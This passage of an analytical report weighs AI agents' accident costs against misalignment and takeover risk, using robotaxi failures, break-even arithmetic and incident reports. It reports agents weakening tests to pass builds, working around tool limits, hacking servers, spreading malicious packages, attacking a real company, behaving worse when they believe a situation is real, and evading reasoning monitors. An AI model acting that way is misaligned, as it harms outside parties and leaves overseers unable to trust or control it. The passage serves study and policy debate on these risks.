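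| Simulated team | Releases per week | Failure rate | Failed releases per week | Median recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, no AI | 17.8 | 1.8% | 0.31 | 2.3 hours |
| Strong, with agents | 23.3 | 1.7% | 0.41 | 1.6 hours |
| Weak, no AI | 3.6 | 23.5% | 0.85 | 8.9 hours |
| Weak, with agents | 4.8 | 16.7% | 0.81 | 5.6 hours |

The weak team's failures per release fell by 29%, but its failures per week fell by only 5%. Most of the drop in the rate came from putting fewer changes into each release, which spread the failures over more releases. The strong team had about a third more failures, even though its failure rate fell slightly. One reason is that the simulated agents sometimes got a failed build to pass by hiding the defect, for example by weakening a test.

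Harm can fall even when failures rise if teams recover faster, as both teams did with agents. Multiplying failures by median recovery time gives a rough figure for hours of trouble per week, which fell from 7.6 to 4.5 for the weak team and from 0.71 to 0.66 for the strong one. These numbers all follow from Alenezi's assumptions about what AI does, none of which anyone has measured directly, so they illustrate the arithmetic but are little evidence about real teams.

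Severity can also rise, as Hochstein fears it will when agents handle an unusually complicated outage. Suppose a company's staff handle 100 outages a year at $10,000 each, for a total of $1 million. Agents handle 99 of them at $2,000 each but mishandle the last, which costs $900,000. The agents' total is $1,098,000, higher than the staff's even though they did better on 99 of the 100 outages.

### A thousand people and a thousand copies

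Correlated failure means many copies of a system fail in the same way at the same time. It can change the worst case without changing the average. Suppose each of 1,000 people and each of 1,000 copies of one model has a 1% chance of making an error on any given day, and each error costs $1,000. The people err independently, but the copies either all get the day's work right or all get it wrong.

| | Average daily loss | Loss on a typical day | Loss on a 1-in-100 bad day |
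|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | $10,000 | about $10,000 | about $18,000 |
| 1,000 copies | $10,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

The human workers would make more than 20 errors on fewer than one day in 500. A firm with $50,000 in reserve could cover the losses from their errors on almost every bad day, but losses from the agent copies' errors could bankrupt it.

Correlated errors are also harder to find in a trial. Over 100 days, the people would make about 1,000 errors, enough for a good estimate of their error rate. The copies would have a 37% chance (0.99 to the hundredth power) of making none, in which case the firm would conclude that they were perfect.

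Real agents fall between these extremes. Copies of a model receive different inputs, so many of their errors are separate. People also make correlated errors, such as when a whole department uses the same wrong tax table. But if a shared fault caused only a tenth of the copies' errors, the firm would still lose the full $1 million, though only on about one day in 1,000.

The example also assumes that an error costs the same whether it happens alone or alongside 999 others. In practice, each error costs more when many happen at once, because the same people have to fix them all.

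### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day.

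Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending far more requests than usual, which slowed the answers and left some cars standing at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Long waits can build up quickly when self-driving cars send more requests than remote workers can answer. In an invented example, the workers can answer 40 requests a minute and normally get 30. If requests double to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 15 minutes. Asking for confirmation is a cautious rule for a single car, but it fails when every car asks the same few people at once.

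Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops were due to ordinary traffic, and the same car could stop more than once. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which can't be right because there were only 829 cars in the area.

The stops still did harm. SFCTA reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

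Unlike human drivers, the robotaxis all had to call the same office before crossing an intersection. But human drivers added to the gridlock too, and nobody has measured how much delay they would have caused without the robotaxis, so the net harm is unknown.

Other fleets have the same weakness. One evening in March 2026, at least 100 Baidu Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads in Wuhan, China, because of what police called a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). Nobody was hurt, but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online.

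The size of the fleet matters more for stoppages like these than for ordinary crashes. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that robotaxis have to be "magnitudes safer" if they are going to expand. That standard is too strict for independent crashes. If robotaxis crash less often than the drivers they replace, a fleet ten times as large has more crashes of its own but reduces total crashes by ten times as much. Reimer has a better case for correlated stoppages, because ten times as many stalled cars could block every route across a district, including the detours.

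### One fix can repair every copy

When many copies of an agent share a fault, one software update can fix them all. In August 2025, Waymo released software that made some cars stop for a school bus and then drive on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The software wrongly concluded that the car was in the bus's way. Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), lists 3,067 affected vehicles, which were all the vehicles running that software. The first known case was on September 22. Waymo began sending out a correction on November 5 and had updated every car by November 17. The fault led to 12 known traffic citations and no collisions.

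The repair took eight weeks from the first known case, far less time than it would take to change the habits of 3,000 human drivers. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, and no update can stop them all. Being able to fix every copy with one update is an advantage for agents, and it grows with the number of copies. But the same update process had put the fault into every car. Releasing software to a small part of the fleet first reduces the worst-case harm, as long as the fault shows up before the rest of the fleet gets the update.

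A shared repair also depends on how well engineers understand the fault. Waymo restricted its freeway driving in May 2026 after its cars had entered closed construction zones, and NHTSA wrote in its recall letter that the permanent remedy was still being developed. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, California, Sataua reports. Six days later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company paused freeway rides in all its markets. Waymo said the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

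Fleet-wide pauses are the quickest remedy, but they also stop cars that would have driven safely. Waymo tightened its weather limits after its cars drove into standing water on faster roads, and every affected car had the interim update by April 20, 2026, according to NHTSA. In November, several robotaxis still got stuck on flooded San Francisco streets and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). During a pause, some passengers switch to human drivers, whose accidents should be counted in the pause's net harm.

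### Who bears the cost

A firm can lower its own costs by moving them to somebody else. At the software company, developers' output doubled, but reviewers had twice as much to read, and the official target counted only merged pull requests. Google's AI code also drew more review comments and used more computing power. But in both cases the firm itself bears the added costs, so it can notice them and decide whether the extra output is worth it.

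The burden on customers and strangers is easier to overlook. During the San Francisco power cut, one passenger in a stopped Waymo gave up on the overloaded help line and walked home, according to Transport Topics. A city supervisor showed video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymo's cars (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo or city workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and first responders moved at least two of the cars. Local News Matters notes that there is no easy way to calculate what such help has cost the city.

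Suppose a parcel company replaces its telephone staff with an agent that pays fewer false claims but also rejects more valid ones. If many customers with valid claims give up, part of the company's saving is a loss to them.

| | With staff | With agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident losses the company bears | $60,000 | $30,000 | −$30,000 |
| Accident losses customers bear | $40,000 | $90,000 | +$50,000 |
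| Total | $100,000 | $120,000 | +$20,000 |

The company's books show a saving of $30,000, while the net accident cost is $20,000. Whether the switch is a loss overall also depends on what else it saves. If the agent is $10,000 a year cheaper to run than the staff, the company gains $40,000, the customers lose $50,000, and the two together are worse off. If the agent is $200,000 cheaper, the company could repay its customers in full and still be far ahead, but it has little reason to do so unless they complain or sue. (Staff who lose their jobs and can't find others bear a further cost.)

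Losses to others are most likely to outweigh a firm's gains when the people harmed can't easily trace the harm or make the firm pay for it. For example, keeping enough remote workers on duty to help robotaxis during a rare blackout would cost the operator money every day, while much of the harm from having too few falls on other road users and patients in ambulances. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote workers it has per car or when it would increase its capacity, according to SFCTA. It had already made changes that reduce the need for remote workers, including a way to tell cars that an area has lost power.

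Third parties can also gain from agents. Pedestrians don't pay for Waymo's rides, but they benefit from its low rate of injury crashes. A fair account would include both that benefit and the delayed ambulance, although they may affect different people. San Francisco officials told the hearing that removing stalled cars was not the city's job, and Waymo's representatives acknowledged this. Billing the operator for each removal would return part of the cost to the company best able to prevent stalls, but it would not help a patient who waited 40 minutes for an ambulance.

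## How does the choice of accounting change the comparison with misalignment risk?

Net accounting makes routine accidents look smaller next to misalignment risk, because it subtracts the errors humans would have made on the same tasks from the accidents but usually subtracts nothing from the harm of misalignment. Whether this changes which risk is larger depends on how likely a misalignment catastrophe is, and people disagree widely about that.

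### The break-even probability

The figures in this example are invented. AI agents cause $10 billion of accidental harm a year, and people doing the same work would have caused $9.5 billion. A misalignment catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Its expected cost per year is $10 trillion multiplied by the probability that it happens that year. The two risks are equal at this probability:

**Break-even probability = yearly accident cost ÷ cost of the catastrophe**

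Under gross accounting, the break-even probability is 0.1% a year ($10 billion ÷ $10 trillion), or one in 1,000. Under net accounting, it is 0.005% a year ($0.5 billion ÷ $10 trillion), or one in 20,000. For anyone who thinks the true probability is above the break-even, misalignment is the larger risk in expected dollars.

| Human baseline | Accident cost after subtraction | Break-even probability per year |
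|---|---|---|
| None subtracted (gross) | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | 0.05% |
| $9 billion | $1 billion | 0.01% |
| $9.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 0.005% |
| $9.9 billion | $0.1 billion | 0.001% |
| $12 billion | −$2 billion | None |

With a baseline of $12 billion, agents prevent more accidental harm than they cause, so their net accident cost is negative. The expected cost of a catastrophe can't be negative, so no probability of catastrophe makes the two costs equal.

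When the human baseline is close to the gross cost, a small error in the baseline causes a large error in the net cost. If the true baseline is 10% below $9.5 billion, the net cost is $1.45 billion and the break-even almost triples. If it is 10% above, the net cost is negative and there is no break-even. Few human baselines are accurate to 10%. Even for robotaxis, two estimates of the human injury-crash rate in San Francisco differ by a factor of more than three.

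The choice between gross and net reverses the ranking only for someone whose probability lies between 0.005% and 0.1%. Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI systems on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). That is far above the range, and it makes the expected cost in the example $1 trillion a year, which is 100 times the gross accident cost and 2,000 times the net. For someone who thinks the chance is one in a million, the expected cost is $10 million, so accidents are the larger risk under either method.

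### What the dollar figures leave out

Ten trillion dollars probably far understates the cost of the kind of catastrophe Christiano has in mind. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots," and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one individual trying to stop the US military. He thinks it "reasonably likely many people would die" during the transition or soon after.

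At $10 million per life, roughly the value US regulators use to evaluate safety rules, $10 trillion equals one million deaths with no other damage. If 1% of the world's population died, about 80 million people, the deaths alone would come to $800 trillion, and the gross break-even would fall from one in 1,000 to one in 80,000. The assumed severity can therefore matter more than the choice of accounting, since it changes the break-even by a factor of 80 here and the accounting changed it by a factor of 20.

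Regulators base the value of a life on what people will pay to avoid small risks, such as a slightly more dangerous job. Nobody knows how to extend that to an event that kills a large part of humanity. Loss of control itself has no price. If AI systems took over without killing anyone and the economy kept growing, the dollar cost could be zero, though most people would consider it a disaster. The takeover might also be permanent. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview, Christiano says that "it would be hard for humanity to recover." PocketOS, by contrast, had its data back within two days.

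Multiplying cost by probability also makes a certain loss of $10 billion every year equal to a 0.1% yearly chance of losing $10 trillion. The world can budget for the certain loss, but it couldn't insure against the $10 trillion loss because the insurers would go bankrupt too. A government that cares about surviving bad years therefore has reason to worry about misalignment even at probabilities somewhat below the break-even point.

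Some of the harm from ordinary agents is hard to price too. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled out a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip went to a spam folder and never reached the police, so it cost almost nothing in dollars. The police department responded that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families." If detectives had followed up the tip, the accounts would have included a few hours of their time but not the harm of giving a family false hope.

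### Does misalignment therefore dominate?

Misalignment may be the risk that matters, but we can't conclude this just because people make nearly as many mistakes as agents and the net cost of agents' accidents is therefore low.

With the $12 billion baseline, the net accident cost is −$2 billion, so misalignment is the larger risk at any probability above zero. This holds even at a probability of one in a trillion, where the expected cost of the catastrophe would be $10 a year. Being larger than a negative accident cost therefore means very little. Showing that misalignment is a serious problem requires an argument that its probability is substantial, and human error rates contain no information about that.

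Researchers can calculate a crash rate by counting crashes, but there have been no AI takeovers to count, so every estimate of the probability rests on judgment about systems that mostly don't exist yet. Someone who can't decide which estimate to believe might take a weighted average. Giving Christiano's 10% a weight of 1%, and treating the risk as zero otherwise, produces an average of 0.1%, which is the gross break-even. A weight of 0.05% is enough to reach the net break-even.

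In this example, a person can rank misalignment below accidents only if they are very confident that Christiano is wrong. But averaging is easy to abuse. If the loss is large enough, any alarming forecast will outweigh every measured harm even when given a tiny weight, however poor the reasons for it are. The weight has to come from assessing the argument, so the premises behind the 10% matter more than the arithmetic.

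### Human fraud and sabotage as a baseline

The quick argument also subtracts the accidents that people would have had from the agents' accidents, but doesn't subtract the harm that people would have done on purpose from the agents' deliberate harm. A consistent comparison would do both, since employees embezzle money, falsify records and sometimes wreck systems when they leave.

Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describe agents that did comparable things in tests, including altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript. Earlier test scenarios included blackmail and corporate espionage. Auditors already look for most of these acts in people, so it is reasonable to compare how often agents and people commit them.

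Suppose one payments clerk in 1,000 steals in a given year, taking $200,000 on average, which is an expected loss of $200 per clerk. If an agent doing the same work falsified payments at an expected cost of $50 a year, its net deliberate harm would be −$150. Subtracting the clerk's expected loss is as sound here as it is for typing errors, because the agent and the clerk handle the same accounts under the same controls, and the sums are of similar size.

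Adding such harm to the main example changes the break-even. We can assume that agents cause $1 billion a year of ordinary deliberate harm, on top of any risk of catastrophe, and that the people they replaced would have caused $3 billion a year.

| Method | Accidents | Ordinary deliberate harm | Break-even probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross for both | $10 billion | $1 billion | 0.09% |
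| Net for accidents only | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | None |
| Net for both | $0.5 billion | −$2 billion | 0.025% |

Subtracting only human accidents would make misalignment look like the larger risk even if a catastrophe were impossible. With the human baseline subtracted from both risks, misalignment is larger only if the yearly probability of catastrophe is above 0.025%, five times the net break-even in the original example.

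Subtracting the harm that human workers would have caused does not reduce the risk of a catastrophe such as an AI takeover of a government, because none of the clerks could have caused one. A human thief can take only what is within reach, and stealing more usually requires accomplices, any of whom may confess. Copies of one model might all be inclined to do the same thing, so correlated failure is a greater danger with misalignment than with honest mistakes.

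Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report defines sabotage risk as the risk of autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. This excludes lesser forms of misalignment, such as flattering users or writing code that works only on the tests. That is roughly the right division for this comparison. A human baseline makes sense for the lesser forms, because human employees also flatter their bosses and cut corners to pass inspections, but it makes much less sense for sabotage on a catastrophic scale.

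Even for ordinary fraud, estimates for agents are less reliable than estimates for humans. Thieves hide what they do, so the recorded human rate is too low, but decades of audits and prosecutions give some idea of how much fraud goes unrecorded. An agent's rate comes mostly from tests, and the agent may behave differently outside them. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic told Claude to assess whether it was in a test or a real deployment before acting. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real. Anthropic had seen no such misbehavior in actual use at that time, but a firm that tested its agent only in staged scenarios could easily underestimate how often the agent would commit fraud.

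Some employees refuse illegal orders or report the managers who give them. Replacing people also removes this protection, which no fraud statistic includes. If agents are less likely to refuse or report, the remaining people could do more deliberate harm, and part of that increase should count against the switch to agents.

### How a change of category moves the result

All of these calculations assume that someone has sorted the harm agents cause into accidents and misalignment. Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions contains cases that could be classed as either. In addition to the cases involving the sensitive form and the data behind a token or a fee, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and used link-shortening services to bypass limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government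 agencies in the United States.

Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence," meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. People do this too. An employee who borrows a colleague's password to finish a report breaks a rule on purpose but is trying to do the assigned job.

The known cases did so little harm that moving them changes no total. If such behavior became expensive, it would. Suppose that persistence accounts for $1 billion of the $10 billion in the original example, and that an analyst moves it from accidents to misalignment:

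| | Gross accidents | Human accidents | Net accidents | Ordinary misalignment, net | Net break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence counted as accident | $10 billion | $9.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0 | 0.005% |
| Agents' persistence moved | $9 billion | $9.5 billion | −$0.5 billion | $1 billion | None |
| Agents' and people's persistence moved | $9 billion | $8.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0 | 0.005% |

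Reclassifying a tenth of the harm turns a net cost into a net saving. The gross break-even changes much less, from 0.1% to 0.08%. The last row assumes that borrowed passwords and similar incidents make up $1 billion of the human baseline. Reclassifying that $1 billion as well restores the original net cost. An analyst who applies a strict definition to agents and a loose one to people can therefore report a saving that results only from the difference in definitions.

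### Mistaken belief or misalignment?

Anthropic's change of mind about its more serious incidents suggests a practical way to classify cases. During a security exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a package containing malicious code to PyPI, an online library that programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. The model repeatedly wrote that everything around it was simulated, so the incident looks like an accident caused by a false belief.

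To test this, Anthropic edited the evidence the model saw and restarted it from various points in the record. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, although it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a separate incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Unlike the other model, it went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

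If correcting a false belief stops a harmful act, the belief was probably the cause and the case is closer to an accident, but an act that continues after the correction is hard to defend as a mistake. By this test, Opus 4.7's attack was at least partly a mistake about what the model was allowed to do, though Anthropic considers the attack reckless because the model almost never questioned its assumption.

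Anthropic calls the incidents "misalignment," using the term more broadly than this report does. Anthropic found biased reasoning and recklessness, but no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. The models pursued the right goal by unacceptable means. Human conduct can be similarly hard to classify, and criminal law treats recklessness as something between carelessness and intent. An incident can also have more than one cause. Anthropic believes these incidents wouldn't have happened if its partner's test environment had been cut off from the internet as planned.

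### What incoherent failures do and don't imply

*The Hot Mess of AI*, which measured how much of a model's error changes from run to run, offers a statistical alternative. Hägele and colleagues split the error as follows:

**Error = bias² + variance**

Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance "error-incoherence." It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction. In one model family, larger models failed more consistently on easy questions and more erratically on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. They therefore predict that capable systems doing hard tasks will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

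If that prediction is right, more future harm should be counted as accidents, which net accounting can offset. But the measure depends on how often something happens, regardless of why. If a harmful act that should never happen occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, its total error is *p*, its squared bias is *p*² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so variance makes up 1 − *p* of the error.

In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. By the formula, variance accounts for about 20% of the error for Mythos 5 and about 70% for the newer models. The same act would count as mostly misalignment in Mythos 5 and mostly accident in the newer models, only because the newer models do it less often. An act that occurs in 1% of runs would be 99% variance even if the model did it deliberately.

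Erratic failures can be most of an agent's failures and still cause a small share of the harm. Suppose an agent fails 1,000 times. In 990 cases it does something senseless that costs $10,000 each time, and in the other 10 it competently pursues a wrong goal and does $10 million of damage each time. Erratic failures are then 99% of the total but cause about 9% of the loss.

Bias can arise because a model departs from its training objective, or because that objective departs from what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the most important limitation of their results, which is that they believe their tasks, such as multiple-choice questions with known answers, had little of the second problem. They worry that this second kind of bias would come to dominate the error as models become more capable if the objective is poor. They conclude that research on badly specified goals,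 and on models that earn high scores without doing the task properly, becomes relatively more important. Their results give a reason to doubt that a model will invent a strange goal and pursue it steadily, but little reassurance about a model that has learned the wrong goal from its training.

### Where an extra dollar prevents the most harm

The best use of safety money depends on how much harm each extra dollar prevents, so even a correct ranking of the two risks wouldn't settle it.

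Suppose a government can spend $100 million on either alignment research or better backups and delayed deletions. The backups and delayed deletions would prevent $600 million of accidents by agents a year. The research would lower the yearly probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, which is worth $100 million a year. The backups and delayed deletions are the better purchase even if the yearly probability of catastrophe is 1%, which makes its expected cost $100 billion, ten times the gross cost of accidents. The research would be the better purchase if it lowered the probability by more than 0.006 percentage points.

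The human baseline doesn't affect this choice, because the backups lower both the gross and the net cost by $600 million. Gross and net accounting could lead to different spending decisions only if the spending also changed how much work agents take over.

It is hard to estimate how much research lowers the probability of a catastrophe, and nobody has measured it. There is some evidence that work on misalignment changes behavior. The drop from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's simulation is large, and more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test that Anthropic had kept out of training. But Anthropic found no single root cause for the behavior and is cautious about applying simulation results to the real world. Reducing one kind of reckless behavior might also do little to prevent a takeover.

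Spending to reduce accidents also has limits. Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers from several attempts at the same question, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. If an agent's error consists of 80 parts variance and 20 parts squared bias, averaging eight attempts cuts the total from 100 to 30, and further attempts can't bring it below 20. Averaging works for a price estimate, which a firm can calculate eight times before sending, but not for deleting a database, because the first attempt can't be undone.

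Some measures reduce both accident and misalignment risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This works whether the agent is confused or misaligned. Checks that rely on the agent's own account are weaker. Anthropic found that monitors designed to look for signs of sabotage in a model's reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident, because the reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitors treated that as true. A firm that can afford only one kind of check should probably choose one that monitors the agent's actions.

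### Does a negative net cost favor faster deployment?

If agents cause $2 billion less accidental harm a year than people would, each year of delay allows $2 billion of harm that deployment would have prevented. The same reasoning underlies RAND's model of driverless cars, in which waiting never saved lives in the long run. The argument is strong as long as deployment changes only accidental harm.

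The reply is that more agents with more access give a misaligned system more opportunities to cause harm. In the example, a $2 billion saving disappears if deployment raises the yearly probability of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points, for instance from 0.10% to 0.12%. Nobody could detect such a small change, so even a company with excellent evidence for the saving can have no evidence about whether the added risk of catastrophe cancels it.

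Access to real systems may matter more than the number of agents. In its first search, Anthropic examined about 141,000 records of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found six in which Claude broke into outside systems, or about one in 23,500. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately turned on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the models and tests differed, many of the 141,000 runs may never have reached the internet, and the first search missed an incident that Anthropic found later. But they show that the number of runs is a poor measure of exposure to this kind of harm.

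In 2025, Anthropic advised caution about giving models roles that combine little human oversight with access to sensitive information. That advice is compatible with deploying many agents quickly. A robotaxi that crashes less often than human drivers can save lives without access to bank accounts, and an agent that drafts invoices doesn't need permission to pay them. The case for delay is much stronger for an agent that runs a company's servers unsupervised, even if it makes fewer mistakes than the engineers it replaced.

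Restricting office agents might also do little about the danger that worries Christiano most. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data center could be so capable that people would have very little chance of controlling it. He wants AI companies to pause further progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. A company could do this while still selling the agents it already has. Those sales help pay for development, but a negative net accident cost is an argument only for using existing agents, not for building more powerful ones before anyone knows how to control them.

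### Which premises the two positions dispute

Christiano's estimate depends on how soon very powerful systems arrive and how likely people are to control them. According to Patel, he sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI companies could have superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year. If a takeover requires such a system, his 10% estimate implies a takeover in about 30% of the cases where such a system exists.

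He also thinks that no current approach on its own has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that, in the Toronto lectures, he worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Hägele and colleagues set this problem aside in their tasks, so their finding that errors are often erratic doesn't contradict him. He expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AI systems will work out how to align their successors.

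Christiano's longer forecast is conditional. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* gives that figure for a future in which AI companies fail to take proactive steps, so 50% is not his overall estimate.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this automation ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organizational change than on capability.

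| Question | Christiano | Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|
| Will automated AI research lead to superintelligence soon? | One-in-three chance within a year without a slowdown | Not to be assumed |
| What limits AI's effects? | A system could escape control even if it never left a data center | Mostly the pace of human and organizational change |
| What should come first? | A pause in algorithmic progress until the companies are secure | Institutional reform and societal resilience |

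The disagreement about organizations matters most for the probability of a takeover. If AI needs people to adopt it, reorganize around it and grant it authority, they have years to notice problems and withdraw that authority. Christiano's scenario doesn't depend on their cooperation. Both views could be right about different effects, because an accounting department may take years to change its procedures while a system inside an AI company improves in weeks.

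The gap between AI agents' performance on checkable and open-ended tasks also affects misalignment risk, though less directly. A takeover would presumably require planning well without clear feedback, so a lasting weakness there would make one less likely. Progress on checkable tasks could still be enough to speed up AI research, since many of its experiments produce a score.

None of these premises concerns how often a clerk pays the wrong invoice or an engineer deletes the wrong directory, but the dispute does affect which precautions are worth taking. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Resilience measures such as tested backups would reduce the cost of accidents whichever forecast is right, and would limit the damage from a misaligned agent that people can still shut down. They would do little against a takeover as Christiano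 defines it, in which nobody can stop the systems responsible.
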